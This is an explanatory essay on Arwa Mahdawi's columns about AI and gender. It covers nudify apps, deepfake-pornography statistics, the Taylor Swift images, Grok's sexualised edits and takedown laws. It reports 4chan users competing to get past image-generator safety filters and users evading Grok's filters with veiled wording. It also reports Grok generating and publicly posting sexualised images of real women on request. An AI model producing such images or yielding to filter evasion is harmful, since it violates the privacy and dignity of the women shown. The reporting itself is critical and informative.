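# Arwa Mahdawi on AI, gender, sexualised deepfakes and AI companions

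## Who Arwa Mahdawi is and how the columns argue

Arwa Mahdawi is a New York-based columnist for the Guardian who writes about politics, popular culture and technology from a feminist perspective. Her columns on artificial intelligence, which go back to at least 2019, cover software that produces fake sexual pictures of real women, chatbots that flatter their users, and influencers who urge mothers to run the household with ChatGPT.

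AI takes up a small share of Mahdawi's output. The media-database profile *Arwa Mahdawi* lists 26 Guardian columns from June to August 2026, on subjects as varied as Gaza, creatine and the US defence secretary's dislike of beards. Four of them, all from June, deal with AI. Mahdawi is a generalist who writes about technology when it is in the news, and she asks much the same questions about it as she does about abortion law or paid leave.

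### Advertising, satire and the weekly round-up

Mahdawi's career also includes advertising. Common Dreams' *Arwa Mahdawi*, an author page on a progressive American news site, describes her as a brand strategist as well as a columnist. Internazionale's *Arwa Mahdawi*, from the Italian weekly that translates some of her work, describes her as a partner in a New York advertising firm and a consultant on technology and marketing. She also created Rent-A-Minority, a satirical website that the RSA's profile *Arwa Mahdawi* sums up as an "Uber for diversity". The site satirically advertised something nobody ought to sell, a device she also uses in her columns.

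Mahdawi's first book, *Strong Female Lead* (2021), starts from the advice that women should "lean in" and behave like men to get ahead. Her publisher presents it as a case for a different model, drawn from women leaders who build trust and invest wisely. She did original research for the book and interviewed many of those leaders, whereas her columns mostly rely on other people's reporting.

Mahdawi makes many of her AI arguments in a round-up called the Week in Patriarchy. It was running by December 2018, when the scholar Kristen Ghodsee, in *Arwa Mahdawi's This Week in Patriarchy* (2018), thanked Mahdawi for recommending an interview with Ghodsee as weekend reading. An edition opens with an argument of several hundred words, followed by short news items, each with a headline and about a paragraph of comment. The last item is often a joke.

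The June 2019 column leads with an app that "undresses" women. It then covers Alabama's manslaughter charge against a woman who lost her pregnancy when someone shot her, the arrest of a Florida woman who had handed her husband's guns to the police, new support for E. Jean Carroll's rape allegation against Donald Trump, the success of the HPV vaccine, and the Dalai Lama's opinion that a female successor would need to be attractive. The June 2026 column on AI and motherhood has the same format, and also covers NASA's all-male Artemis III crew and the criminalisation of LGBTQ+ people in Niger.

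The columns are persuasive partly because of their layout. When an item about a fake nude appears beside one about a prosecution over a lost pregnancy, the fake nude looks like another case of other people controlling women's bodies. That may well be right, but Mahdawi leaves readers to make the connection rather than arguing for it.

### The terms, and what changed technically

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. Many deepfakes are sexual, and the people who make them sometimes defend them. The University of Notre Dame's *A horrifying new AI app swaps women into porn videos*, a teaching summary of an article by the journalist Karen Hao, mentions a face-swapping website whose operators called it a safe way to explore sexual fantasies. But the person whose face is used never agreed to be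 part of the fantasy. Such deepfakes are a form of non-consensual intimate imagery, a broader term for sexual or nude pictures, real or AI-generated, that someone makes or shares without the subject's consent.

A nudify tool is an app, website or chatbot function that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or near-nude image. People could fake such images long before AI. A columnist for the Santa Barbara Independent remarks that Photoshop allowed it decades ago but required some skill. To make a convincing fake, the user had to find a suitable body, then match the pose, skin tone and light.

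Machine learning moved that work from the user to the developer. The man behind DeepNude, the app in the 2019 column, began with open-source code from the University of California at Berkeley, Jezebel reported. Code of this type learns from example pictures using two networks. One generates an image, and the other scores how closely it resembles the real examples. Training repeatedly adjusts the first network based on that score until its images pass as real. The developer only has to do this once, and after that users just upload a photo. Newer image models, trained on enormous collections of captioned pictures, can alter a photo to fit a typed sentence, so a user can do the whole job with a single request.

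This software fills in a nude body from patterns in its training pictures and leaves the face alone. Because the person is still recognisable, the picture can harm them even though it doesn't show their real body.

An AI companion is a chatbot used or designed as a friend, romantic partner or sexual partner. Researchers on violence against women have started to treat chatbots as a separate subject. For example, *Invisible No More* (2026), a British report with public research funding, uses the label "chatbot-VAWG", where VAWG stands for violence against women and girls.

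Gender bias in AI is a system's tendency to treat or portray women and men differently, usually because it repeats patterns in its training data or design. The standard example of bias from training data is Amazon's experimental recruiting software, which the company trained on past applications, mostly from men. Fortune (2018) reported that the software marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon's engineers tried to correct this but concluded that they could not stop the software from discriminating in new ways. Recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them entirely.

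Bias can also come from a design decision. UN News' *Are robots sexist?* covers a UNESCO report on why most voice assistants had female names and submissive personalities. UNESCO said this was because hardly any women worked on the technical teams. The report took its title, *I'd Blush If I Could*, from a stock reply that Apple's Siri gave in its default female voice.

Suspected bias is easier to find than proven bias. In *Is AI innately sexist?*, Patel (2020) recounts how the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained in November 2019 that Apple's new credit card had given him a limit 20 times his wife's, although she had the better credit score and they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar gap, and New York's financial regulator said it would investigate. In March 2021 the regulator said it had found no unlawful discrimination. The couples had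 seen a real difference in their limits but had no way to see what caused it.

### The DeepNude column of June 2019

Mahdawi's method is easiest to follow in the lead item of that June 2019 round-up, *An app using AI to 'undress' women offers a terrifying glimpse into the future*. It begins like an advertisement: "Want to see Taylor Swift naked? There's an app for that." (Fake sexual images of Swift did spread across social media in January 2024.) Mahdawi then corrects this to say that there *was* an app. DeepNude's creators had withdrawn it, saying that the world was "not yet ready", after a Vice article caused an outcry. Mahdawi agrees, but says the world had better get ready because more apps will come and they will be more sophisticated.

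Mahdawi then turns to the public debate about deepfakes, which in 2019 centred on worries about politicians and faked speeches. She takes up a complaint by Mary Anne Franks, president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, who had told the Huffington Post that the technology started with sexual images of women and that people seemed to have forgotten this. Deepfakes were already harming women without any public role. Mahdawi adds that the law offered victims very little and that they could not protect themselves, short of staying off the internet. She ends with Amnesty International figures on the abuse of women online and a warning that, unless people take online misogyny seriously, women "may not be able to exist online".

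The forecast of more apps was the boldest factual claim in the piece, and the nudify tools of 2025 and 2026 show that it was correct. It was well founded even at the time. The Next Web's *This repulsive app generates nudes from photos of clothed women* (2019) noted that DeepNude ran offline after a download, so withdrawing the app did not remove the copies already on people's computers. Its underlying code was also public.

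Mahdawi's claim about motive is harder to assess. She writes that the motivation behind much of this technology is to control and humiliate women, and cites DeepNude's design as evidence, because when Vice tried the app on a picture of a man, it "replaced his pants with a vulva". That result shows whom the developer built the app for but not why he built it, since a program trained only on pictures of women will put a woman's body on anybody. The creators themselves talked about entertainment. Still, someone chose those pictures, and chose to release an app whose only function was to strip women. The evidence about users is stronger. The Santa Barbara columnist mentions arrests of men who made and distributed explicit images of former wives and girlfriends as revenge, which is hard to read as anything except humiliation.

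Mahdawi's short column cites Amnesty's figures on Twitter abuse without saying whom Amnesty studied. She reports that, on average, someone sends a woman an abusive or problematic tweet every 30 seconds, and that black women are 84% more likely than white women to be mentioned in one. Amnesty derived both numbers from tweets that mentioned 778 politicians and journalists in Britain and the United States. The figures are good evidence that prominent women get a great deal of abuse and that black women get more of it. They are much weaker evidence about the private individuals who, Mahdawi argues a few paragraphs earlier, are ignored in the debate about deepfakes.

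Mahdawi took her facts from Vice, the Huffington Post and Amnesty, and did not test the app, survey its users or interview its victims herself. She argues from those facts that the press was worrying about the wrong victims, and that one developer's retreat did not resolve the problem. A column can establish judgements like these if the reported facts are accurate, but showing how many women nudify tools have harmed, or whether a given law would help, requires other evidence.

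### Misogyny, money and the AI companies

According to the profile, Mahdawi plays down the fashionable despair about relationships with men in *Is heterosexuality hopeless?* (June 2026) and argues that misogyny and capitalism explain more. This is close to her general position. She uses both explanations in her writing on AI, though not always equally.

Mahdawi's 2019 argument rests almost entirely on misogyny. In her view the inequality comes first and the software makes it easier to act on, so she directs her demand at society's tolerance of abuse and at the social media platforms that had done little to curb it. She doesn't discuss how DeepNude made money, though her background in marketing would have helped her do it well. The Next Web reported that the software was free to try and cost $50 to use without its large watermark. The creators had listed watermarks among their safety measures,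 so they were charging customers to remove one of those measures.

By 2026 Mahdawi's columns focus much more on who profits. When the longevity entrepreneur Bryan Johnson and his girlfriend, Kate Tolo, began collecting menstrual data in the name of women's health, Mahdawi accepted that research on the subject has gaps. She also pointed out that their company sells supplements and was preparing products for women.

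Mahdawi starts from misogyny, which explains better than a focus on privacy would why DeepNude worked only on women and why the victims got so little attention. Her approach is weaker on remedies. Someone who started from privacy would see the app as a violation of consent that could happen to anyone, and would probably ask for a law that protects everyone alike. "Taking online misogyny seriously" is not yet a policy, and in her 2019 column Mahdawi names no offence that legislators should create and no duty that a platform should carry. She made more specific demands later, in her columns on regulation.

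The gender columns also reflect a broader distrust of technology companies and their owners. In a column that Internazionale ran in May 2026, Mahdawi wrote that firms like Flock, which sells licence-plate cameras, are worrying because their surveillance network is so large and its data so easy to access. In June she treated "Elias Thorne", a character who keeps appearing in AI-generated stories, as a sign that models may decline in quality as they learn from one another's output. Two more June columns presented Elon Musk's approach to a trillion-dollar fortune, and then his reaching it, as a danger to democracy. That month she also wrote about Pope Leo XIV, who had just published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal papal letter, comparing the AI race to the Tower of Babel. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) summarised his fear of a technology that concentrates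 power, weakens truth and turns people into data points. According to the profile's summary, Mahdawi's column, *Thank God for Pope Leo. He's the leader our world desperately needs*, praised him as a rare moral voice against both authoritarian politics and unregulated AI, and highlighted his warning that democracy suffers when respect for truth weakens.

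## Deepfake pornography and the Taylor Swift images, 2023 to 2024

Mahdawi returned to the subject in April 2023 with a Guardian column headlined *Nonconsensual deepfake porn is an emergency that is ruining lives*. Editors usually write newspaper headlines, but this one fits her 2019 argument that deepfakes were already hurting women while the press worried about politicians. "Emergency" refers to the scale and speed of the problem, and implies that lawmakers and companies ought to act quickly. "Ruining lives" is a claim about harm, which needs some explaining when the pictures are fake.

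### How a fake picture does harm

On 30 January 2023, two months before the column appeared, a video-game streamer known as QTCinderella went live on Twitch, crying, because she wanted people to see "what pain looks like". The journalist River Page recounts that a male streamer, Atrioc, had bought deepfake porn of two other women who streamed on Twitch and then accidentally revealed the name of the site to his viewers. The site also had deepfake porn of QTCinderella.

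Her distress probably came from knowing that colleagues and fans could watch her in sexual scenes she had never agreed to. It didn't depend on anyone believing the videos were real, since people who visit a deepfake site know they are fake.

In other cases it matters whether people believe the picture. Noelle Martin was 18 when she found pornographic images online that combined her face, taken from her social media accounts, with another woman's body. She told Euronews (2023) that it was "a lifelong sentence" and could destroy a person's employability and relationships. An employer who searches for a name may not know the results are fake, or may not want to find out. Blackmailers also rely on realism. An opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2024) describes a 14-year-old who sent debit card details to someone threatening to post fakes that looked "SCARY real".

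*Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) distinguishes the harm of distributing a sexual deepfake from the harm of making one. Distribution can lead to threats, and abusers have used it to silence women who campaign against sexual violence. Making the image is an invasion of sexual privacy, which the legal scholars Chesney and Citron, cited in the paper, describe as exploiting one person's sexual identity for another's gratification.

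The distinction matters for the law because a ban on sharing doesn't cover a man who makes a fake of a colleague and keeps it on his phone. If she never learns of it, it hasn't ruined her life in any ordinary sense. One can still think he has wronged her, but that is a moral judgement that no survey of victims could confirm.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research on AI risks, supports the main point that identifying an intimate image as AI-generated doesn't necessarily prevent the harm. It also calls for more extensive, longer-term research into how deepfakes affect individuals. Most of the evidence that deepfakes ruin lives is testimony, which is good evidence that the harm is real and of how it happens. But victims who speak to journalists aren't a random sample, so their accounts don't show how many others recover quickly or never do.

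Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), which draws on a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, found that young people overwhelmingly regard deepfake nudes as abuse that harms the person shown.

### Who counted 95,820 videos, and how

To show the scale of the problem, people usually cited Home Security Heroes' *2023 State of Deepfakes* (2023), which covered 85 channels and more than 100 websites. It counted 95,820 deepfake videos online in 2023, up 550% since 2019. Of these, 98% were pornographic, and women made up 99% of the people targeted in the pornographic videos. *Generative AI fueling spread of deepfake pornography across the internet* (Hurst, 2023) describes Home Security Heroes, which is not a research institute, as a website that aims to protect people from online identity fraud.

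The 2019 baseline comes from *The State of Deepfakes*, a report by Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection. Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) counted 14,678 videos that summer, and the 2023 total is about six and a half times as large. They searched for "deepfake" on the ten most popular pornography sites and recorded the number of results. They then found dedicated deepfake sites through Google and forum links, and ran a program on the five largest to collect every video's title and, where possible, its view count. They extracted names from the titles and looked these up in Wikidata, an open database, to get each person's gender, nationality and profession.

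This method works well for actresses but would mostly miss a student or an ex-wife, even if a video of her were on the site, because Wikidata's entries are for well-known people. Ajder and colleagues found that 99% of the people in the pornographic videos worked in entertainment. That may be roughly true of those five sites, which catered to fans of celebrities, but it is weak evidence of whom deepfakes target in general.

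FactCheckNI, a Northern Irish fact-checking service, examined the figures after three members of the Northern Ireland Assembly quoted such statistics in January 2026. It judged that evidence supported them, said that the two reports had used similar methods, and cautioned that the technology was changing fast. That is fair on the percentages, which agree closely between 2019 and 2023. The totals look shakier:

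- WIRED (2023) reported an independent researcher's count of at least 244,625 videos uploaded to just 35 sites over seven years. Of these, 113,000 had gone up in the first nine months of 2023, more than the whole Home Security Heroes total.
- According to Hurst, Home Security Heroes found 303 million views across the ten leading deepfake pornography sites. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) gives 1.5 billion views for a single site in November 2023, for 43,000 videos of 3,800 people.
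- An undated article in Vogue Singapore, apparently from about 2021, quotes a figure of 85,000 deepfakes from Sensity, as Deeptrace had renamed itself. If that is right, most of the 550% rise had happened well before 2023, and the newer generative tools can't explain it.

These sources may have treated duplicates and deleted videos differently, so the highest number isn't necessarily the most accurate. But 95,820 is best read as a low count of the videos that were easy to find.

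It also left out anything that wasn't a video on a public site. Still images are much quicker to make, and Murphy (2023), in *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos*, reported that 24 million people visited undressing websites in September 2023 alone. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a British survey paper, cites news reports that people used tools on the messaging app Telegram to make fake nudes of more than 680,000 women. GZERO Media's *Deepfake porn targets high schoolers* reported that students at Westfield High School in New Jersey passed round manipulated pictures of 30 girls, including 14-year-old Francesca Mani, who then campaigned for a law. No search of pornography sites would have found those pictures. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2023) that she was seeing more "ordinary people with ordinary targets", and that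 many victims never find out.

The 99% figure describes the people in deepfake pornography on these sites and may not apply to victims in general. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% of respondents said they had been victims, and men reported this more often than women. This doesn't refute the video counts, which measured whom people put in pornography for an audience. The survey covered only what respondents knew had happened to them, so it missed anyone who hadn't discovered a fake.

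Survey estimates also depend on how the question is worded. An earlier survey by Flynn and colleagues, which *Behind the Deepfake* summarises, found that 14.1% of respondents had been victims, but it included digitally altered images of any kind and threats to share them.

These counts are all out of date. University at Buffalo (2026), written by a computer scientist at the university, cites an estimate by the security firm DeepStrike that deepfakes of all kinds rose from about 500,000 in 2023 to 8 million in 2025. That is a fourfold rise each year, or 300%, not the "nearing 900%" quoted beside it. DeepStrike's 2023 figure is five times the Home Security Heroes figure for the same year.

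A better approach is to count the tools. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models, each made to generate pictures of a particular person. They had been downloaded just under 15 million times in total since late 2022. Of more than 2,000 models that the researchers examined closely, 96% targeted women, and the targets ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers. This confirms the gender imbalance without relying on pornography sites or Wikidata. The count doesn't measure victims or images either, because one model can produce any number of pictures.

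### The Swift images, January 2024

The Taylor Swift images, which brought deepfake pornography to the White House's attention, probably began as a game. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* reports that the network-analysis firm Graphika traced them to the message board 4chan, where users were competing to get past the filters meant to stop AI tools from producing pornography. The users targeted famous women, from singers to politicians.

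This complicates the motive Mahdawi proposed in 2019, which was to control and humiliate women, because some of the players evidently enjoyed beating the software. But they could have tested a filter in many other ways, and they chose to make lewd and sometimes violent pictures of real women.

Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, quoting the technology site 404 Media, reports that the same images appeared in a Telegram group devoted to abusive pictures of women a day before they flooded X. The group's tools included a free Microsoft image generator, and Microsoft blocked the relevant keywords within hours of the story spreading.

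The images went viral on X on Wednesday 24 January. The Verge, also quoted by Platformer, reported that one post drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts in the roughly 17 hours before X removed it. Daily Dot reported 22 million views, and NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* reported 27 million in 19 hours. Washington Examiner's *White House ‘alarmed’ by Taylor Swift AI-generated sexually explicit images* (2024) gave 47 million for one image, which became the commonly cited figure. The numbers may differ because reporters checked at different times or looked at different posts. Views on X also measure how often a post appears on screens, not how many people saw it.

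Swift's fans did much of the work of getting the post removed by organising a mass-reporting campaign. They also urged one another not to give the images more attention. X suspended the account, but other users had already reposted the pictures, and in some regions X was promoting "Taylor Swift AI" as a trending topic.

On Friday 26 January the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, called the images alarming and said Congress should legislate. Wulfsohn (2024), in *White House calls explicit AI-generated Taylor Swift images 'alarming'*, quotes her as saying social media companies make "their own independent decisions" about content, though she added that they have an important role.

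By Sunday X had blocked searches for Swift's name. An executive called this "a temporary action" taken out of caution, according to Reuters' *Taylor Swift searches blocked on X after fake explicit images spread* (2024). The block also hid ordinary posts about the singer. Users could easily get around it by putting quotation marks around her name, as Associated Press' *X restores Taylor Swift searches after deepfake explicit images triggered temporary block* (2024) noted. X lifted the block by Tuesday.

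Platformer blamed X first, because Elon Musk had dismantled the teams that enforced its rules, but argued that better moderation would not be enough, since free tools would soon make more realistic pictures and nobody would be able to block a keyword. X's own chatbot, Grok, later became a source of such images. Henry and Witt (2024), in *Taylor Swift Deepfakes*, are closer to Mahdawi's 2019 position. They argue that people have long turned new technologies against women, and that the remedy has to include addressing the underlying inequality. The two accounts are compatible, though a platform can hire moderators within months and nobody knows how long it would take to end misogyny.

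### Whether it should take a celebrity

Several feminist writers disliked the sudden interest in deepfakes. Manavis (2024), in *The danger of deepfakes goes far beyond Taylor Swift*, asked why politicians and regulators got serious only after an attack on a global star, when the people who make deepfakes often choose women they know. Ms. Magazine's *If It Can Happen to Taylor Swift* (2024) imagined the anger of earlier victims, for whom "no one said a word". In Saner's *Can Anything Stop The Deepfakes?* (2024), Martin similarly said that ordinary women don't have defenders like Swift's.

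The complaint is partly about fairness, but attention to a celebrity can also lead to the wrong remedy. Blocking a search term makes some sense when millions of people are typing in a name, but it doesn't help a schoolgirl whose classmates have the picture in a group chat. Swift's fans could flood X with reports, while an unnamed woman described by UN News (2026) waited days for platforms to respond and wondered whether anyone would believe her. Platformer describes another case from the same month as the Swift images, in which 4chan users watched livestreams of municipal courts and made fake nudes of women who took the witness stand.

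The usual view is that Swift's case prompted politicians to act. Nunes (2024) makes this connection in her title, *Taylor Swift’s AI porn deepfakes have prompted a wave of proposals*, and urges Congress and the states to follow through on them. One result was the DEFIANCE Act of 2024, a bipartisan bill that would let victims sue.

State laws give less support to the celebrity theory. Texas, Minnesota and New York criminalised non-consensual deepfake pornography in 2023 (Fortune, 2023), before anyone posted the Swift images on X. Platformer counted ten states with laws in January 2024, and The Markup (2024) also listed ten in March, with Indiana about to join them. Sharon Negele, the Republican who wrote Indiana's bill, said she acted after hearing about a high school teacher whose students had circulated deepfakes of her.

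Six weeks is too short to judge how a scandal affects legislation, and Swift probably helped in Washington, where there had been less progress. But the Indiana law began with a teacher, and Congress did not pass a federal law against publishing such images until 2025.

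## Nudify tools, Grok and the demand for regulation, 2025 to 2026

That federal law is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. Two weeks earlier, Maiberg (2025) had reported in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* that X users were getting Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the site, to publicly remove women's clothes in photos they had posted there.

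None of the summer 2026 columns in the profile *Arwa Mahdawi* is about nudify tools or Grok's images. But events since 2025 test Mahdawi's 2019 forecast of more undressing apps and her warning that women might not be able to exist online.

### The business before Grok

The forecast had come true well before Grok. The think tank ISD found dozens of nudify apps and websites that together drew nearly 21 million visitors in May 2025, a figure it repeats in *AI tools being used to produce misogynistic content, harm women* (2026). Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported in *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* that ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits that October, up 4% in six months. One of them, Clothoff, had more than doubled its traffic. The totals cover different sets of sites, and neither exceeds the 24 million visitors counted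 in September 2023, so the overall market may have been large and fairly flat.

Big companies earned money from nudify tools. Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for them on Meta's platforms in 2025, and X was selling its blue badge to one popular tool. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh quotes an X post asking readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. Marsh's organisation, AlgorithmWatch, was studying such material and says X blocked the research.

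### How Grok came to undress people in public

Musk announced on Christmas Eve 2025 that Grok would now edit images and video, according to The New York Times' *There’s One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (2026). The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that the feature reached X's users on 29 December.

Grok has its own account on X. A user could reply to a stranger's photo asking Grok to put her in a bikini, and the account would post the altered picture publicly under the original. With an ordinary nudify tool, the user has to find the site, upload the photo and then decide whether to show anyone the result. On X, one request both created the fake and published it, often where the woman's followers would see it.

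On 31 December Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests soared. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting with it, about 14 times as many. According to Dawn's *From guardrails to gaslighting*, Reuters counted 102 public requests for bikini edits in ten minutes, mostly targeting young women.

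Some of these requests were jokes among friends or at Musk's expense, but others are hard to read that way. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* describes a bikini added to an image of the corpse of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis on 7 January, and a swastika bikini added to a photo of a Holocaust survivor. Neither picture makes much sense as a sexual fantasy. They are better evidence than DeepNude's design was for Mahdawi's 2019 claim that people use this technology to humiliate women, at least for the users who made those requests.

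X first responded by limiting the feature to paying users, on 8 January according to Conger and colleagues and 9 January according to The Independent. The number of images fell sharply, but Futurism pointed out that subscribers could still undress people. X was therefore charging for the function that had caused the outcry, much as DeepNude's creators had charged to remove their watermark.

Under the broader restrictions of 14 January, Grok's account on X would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing for any user, anywhere. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes a second, weaker promise that Grok would stop generating pictures of real people in bikinis where such pictures are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly stopped producing bikini edits, though it still put people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that Grok's separate app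 and website continued to produce sexual content in private.

In June 2026 WIRED found that Grok's site still hosted sexualised deepfakes of famous women, as IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same investigation, adds that users got round the filters with veiled descriptions and that ChatGPT and Claude block comparable requests immediately. If they do, xAI could have done much more with existing technology.

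### One million, two million or three

The published estimates of how many images Grok made differ enormously, mostly because researchers were counting different things.

| Source of the count | Material | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, sorted by two AI models with human spot checks | 31 December to 8 January | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, 41% of 4.4 million |
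| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | Random sample of 20,000 images | 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million sexualised images of men, women or children, 65% of 4.6 million |
| Copyleaks, an AI-detection company | The stream of images it could observe | 31 December | Roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute |
| A Trinity College Dublin researcher | Individual posts | Around the New Year | A catalogue of almost 500 cases |

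The CCDH, a campaigning research group that Musk once sued, found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. With a random sample that large, chance alone would move the estimated total by only about 30,000 either way. The group's figure of 23,000 images of children is less precise because it is based on 101 pictures, which gives a sampling error range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

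The estimates of 1.8 million and 3 million differ mostly because Conger and colleagues counted only images of women. The Independent reports that almost two million of the CCDH's images showed women, so the two teams nearly agree on that count, despite using different methods and slightly different dates.

Both totals depend on what counts as sexualised. The CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would include Musk's picture of himself. TechSpot reported that Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, put the sexualised share at 85%. Neither large count measured consent, so they don't show that there were three million non-consensual deepfakes.

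Copyleaks did try to judge consent, and called its estimate of one image a minute conservative. That rate would produce only about 16,000 images over eleven days, but the company looked at just part of the traffic on the first day of the surge. The Dublin catalogue can't be used to calculate a total, but it shows what individual users asked for, which a statistical model that sorts pictures doesn't.

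Conger and colleagues compare the flood of Grok images with the 43,000 videos on MrDeepFakes, which closed in 2025. A bikini edit is usually less explicit than a pornographic video, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in harm, though not in reach, since people had to go looking for MrDeepFakes.

### An experiment in getting pictures removed

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a woman reports a nude deepfake on X, well before the Grok episode. The researchers, mostly at the University of Michigan, generated nude pictures of five women who do not exist, and used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that the faces matched nobody real. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, with the same hashtags.

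The team then reported the 50 posts, posing as the women in them. They reported 25 through X's form for non-consensual nudity, with a message that began "This is a photo of me." They reported the other 25 as copyright violations under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law that record labels and film studios use against piracy. In both messages, they said that the woman did not consent and asked X to remove the picture immediately.

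X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking about 20 hours on average. It removed none of the pictures in the other group during the three weeks of the study. It temporarily suspended the five accounts that posted the copyright group's pictures and took no action against the other five, although its policy was to suspend accounts immediately and permanently for posting non-consensual nudity.

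The experiment was small, and X handled the copyright reports in batches, removing all the pictures of one woman within minutes of each other, so it made closer to five decisions than 25. The posts also averaged only eight views, and X might have acted faster on a picture that was spreading. Still, the pictures were identical, and five out of five against none out of five is hard to attribute to chance.

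X has a stronger legal reason to act on copyright notices than on privacy complaints. A platform that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its legal protection and become liable for the infringement. For most other things that users post, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields the platform whether it acts or not. The two kinds of complaint also differ in practice, which the researchers somewhat underplay. X allows consensual nudity, so a moderator who gets a privacy complaint has to work out whether the woman agreed, but can simply process a copyright notice because it is a formal legal statement.

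Copyright is still a poor substitute for a privacy law. It helps a woman only if she owns the rights to the picture, usually because she took it herself. X also gives the name and address on a copyright complaint to the person who posted the image, who may be the man she is afraid of.

In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), Li drew a general lesson, "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." The audit supports this for X in 2024. It also makes Mahdawi's demand that people take online misogyny seriously somewhat more concrete, because X already had a strict written policy and did not act on it.

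### Who is liable for what

Lawmakers can target the person who makes a fake, the person who publishes it, the platform that hosts it or the company that supplies the tool, and countries have chosen differently.

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, and Hogan Lovells' *Take It Down Act* explains that this includes machine-generated images. The penalty is up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove a reported image within 48 hours, along with identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this requirement, and Hindi gives the civil penalty as $53,088 per violation.

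Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and platforms by the deadline and found some way to report such images on all but Apple's App Store. X had added a reporting option that names the Act. A reporting form is not enough on its own, as X's old one showed.

The Act would not have covered many of the Grok images even if its takedown duty had been in force, because they showed people in bikinis. Jezebel's *Trump Signed a Bipartisan Deepfake Revenge Porn Bill* quotes the Act's definition of an intimate image, which centres on uncovered genitals, nipples and anuses and on sexual acts.

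The Act also doesn't cover people who make a fake and keep it to themselves. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue those who make or share sexual deepfakes, without waiting for a prosecutor. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but House leaders had still not scheduled a vote at the end of November, according to YAC News' *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026), a report from a strongly partisan site.

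The criminal law goes further in England and Wales. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share a sexual deepfake without consent, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create one or ask someone else to, with effect from February 2026. The definition includes people shown in their underwear. Ofcom, which regulates the platforms, can fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue. It opened an investigation into X over Grok on 12 January 2026, and that month ministers promised to outlaw the supply of nudify tools.

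An amendment to the EU's AI Act banned nudification apps from 2 December 2026, according to *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (European Commission, 2026). The ban targets the tools directly and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Of these laws, it comes closest to addressing Mahdawi's 2019 point that withdrawing one app would not stop the next. By 5 December it had applied for three days, too short a time to show whether regulators can enforce it against developers outside Europe.

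Several governments acted against Grok before they had laws designed for it. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it, and TechSpot listed France, India, Australia and Brazil among the countries investigating. In June, InternetUA reported, Canada's privacy commissioner issued preliminary findings that xAI may have broken federal law by not building in protections from the start. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, told investors it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, some of them about Grok.

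Victims have also sued, including Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, in January. On 18 November Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, filed a complaint, which Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) describes in detail. She alleges that Grok, at users' request, posted pictures that put her in lingerie and removed her hijab, and that when she reported them, X hid them only from her. Police advised her to make her account private. Her allegations are unproven, but that advice is very close to the outcome Mahdawi had warned about, in which the woman withdraws from public view while the pictures stay up.

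### Free speech and the responsibility of platforms

X said in January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That treats Grok as a tool like Photoshop and the user as the only author. But xAI's software produced the images and, unlike Photoshop, also posted them from xAI's own account under the victims' photos. This makes it harder to claim the protection that Section 230 gives platforms for other people's posts, though American courts have yet to settle the question.

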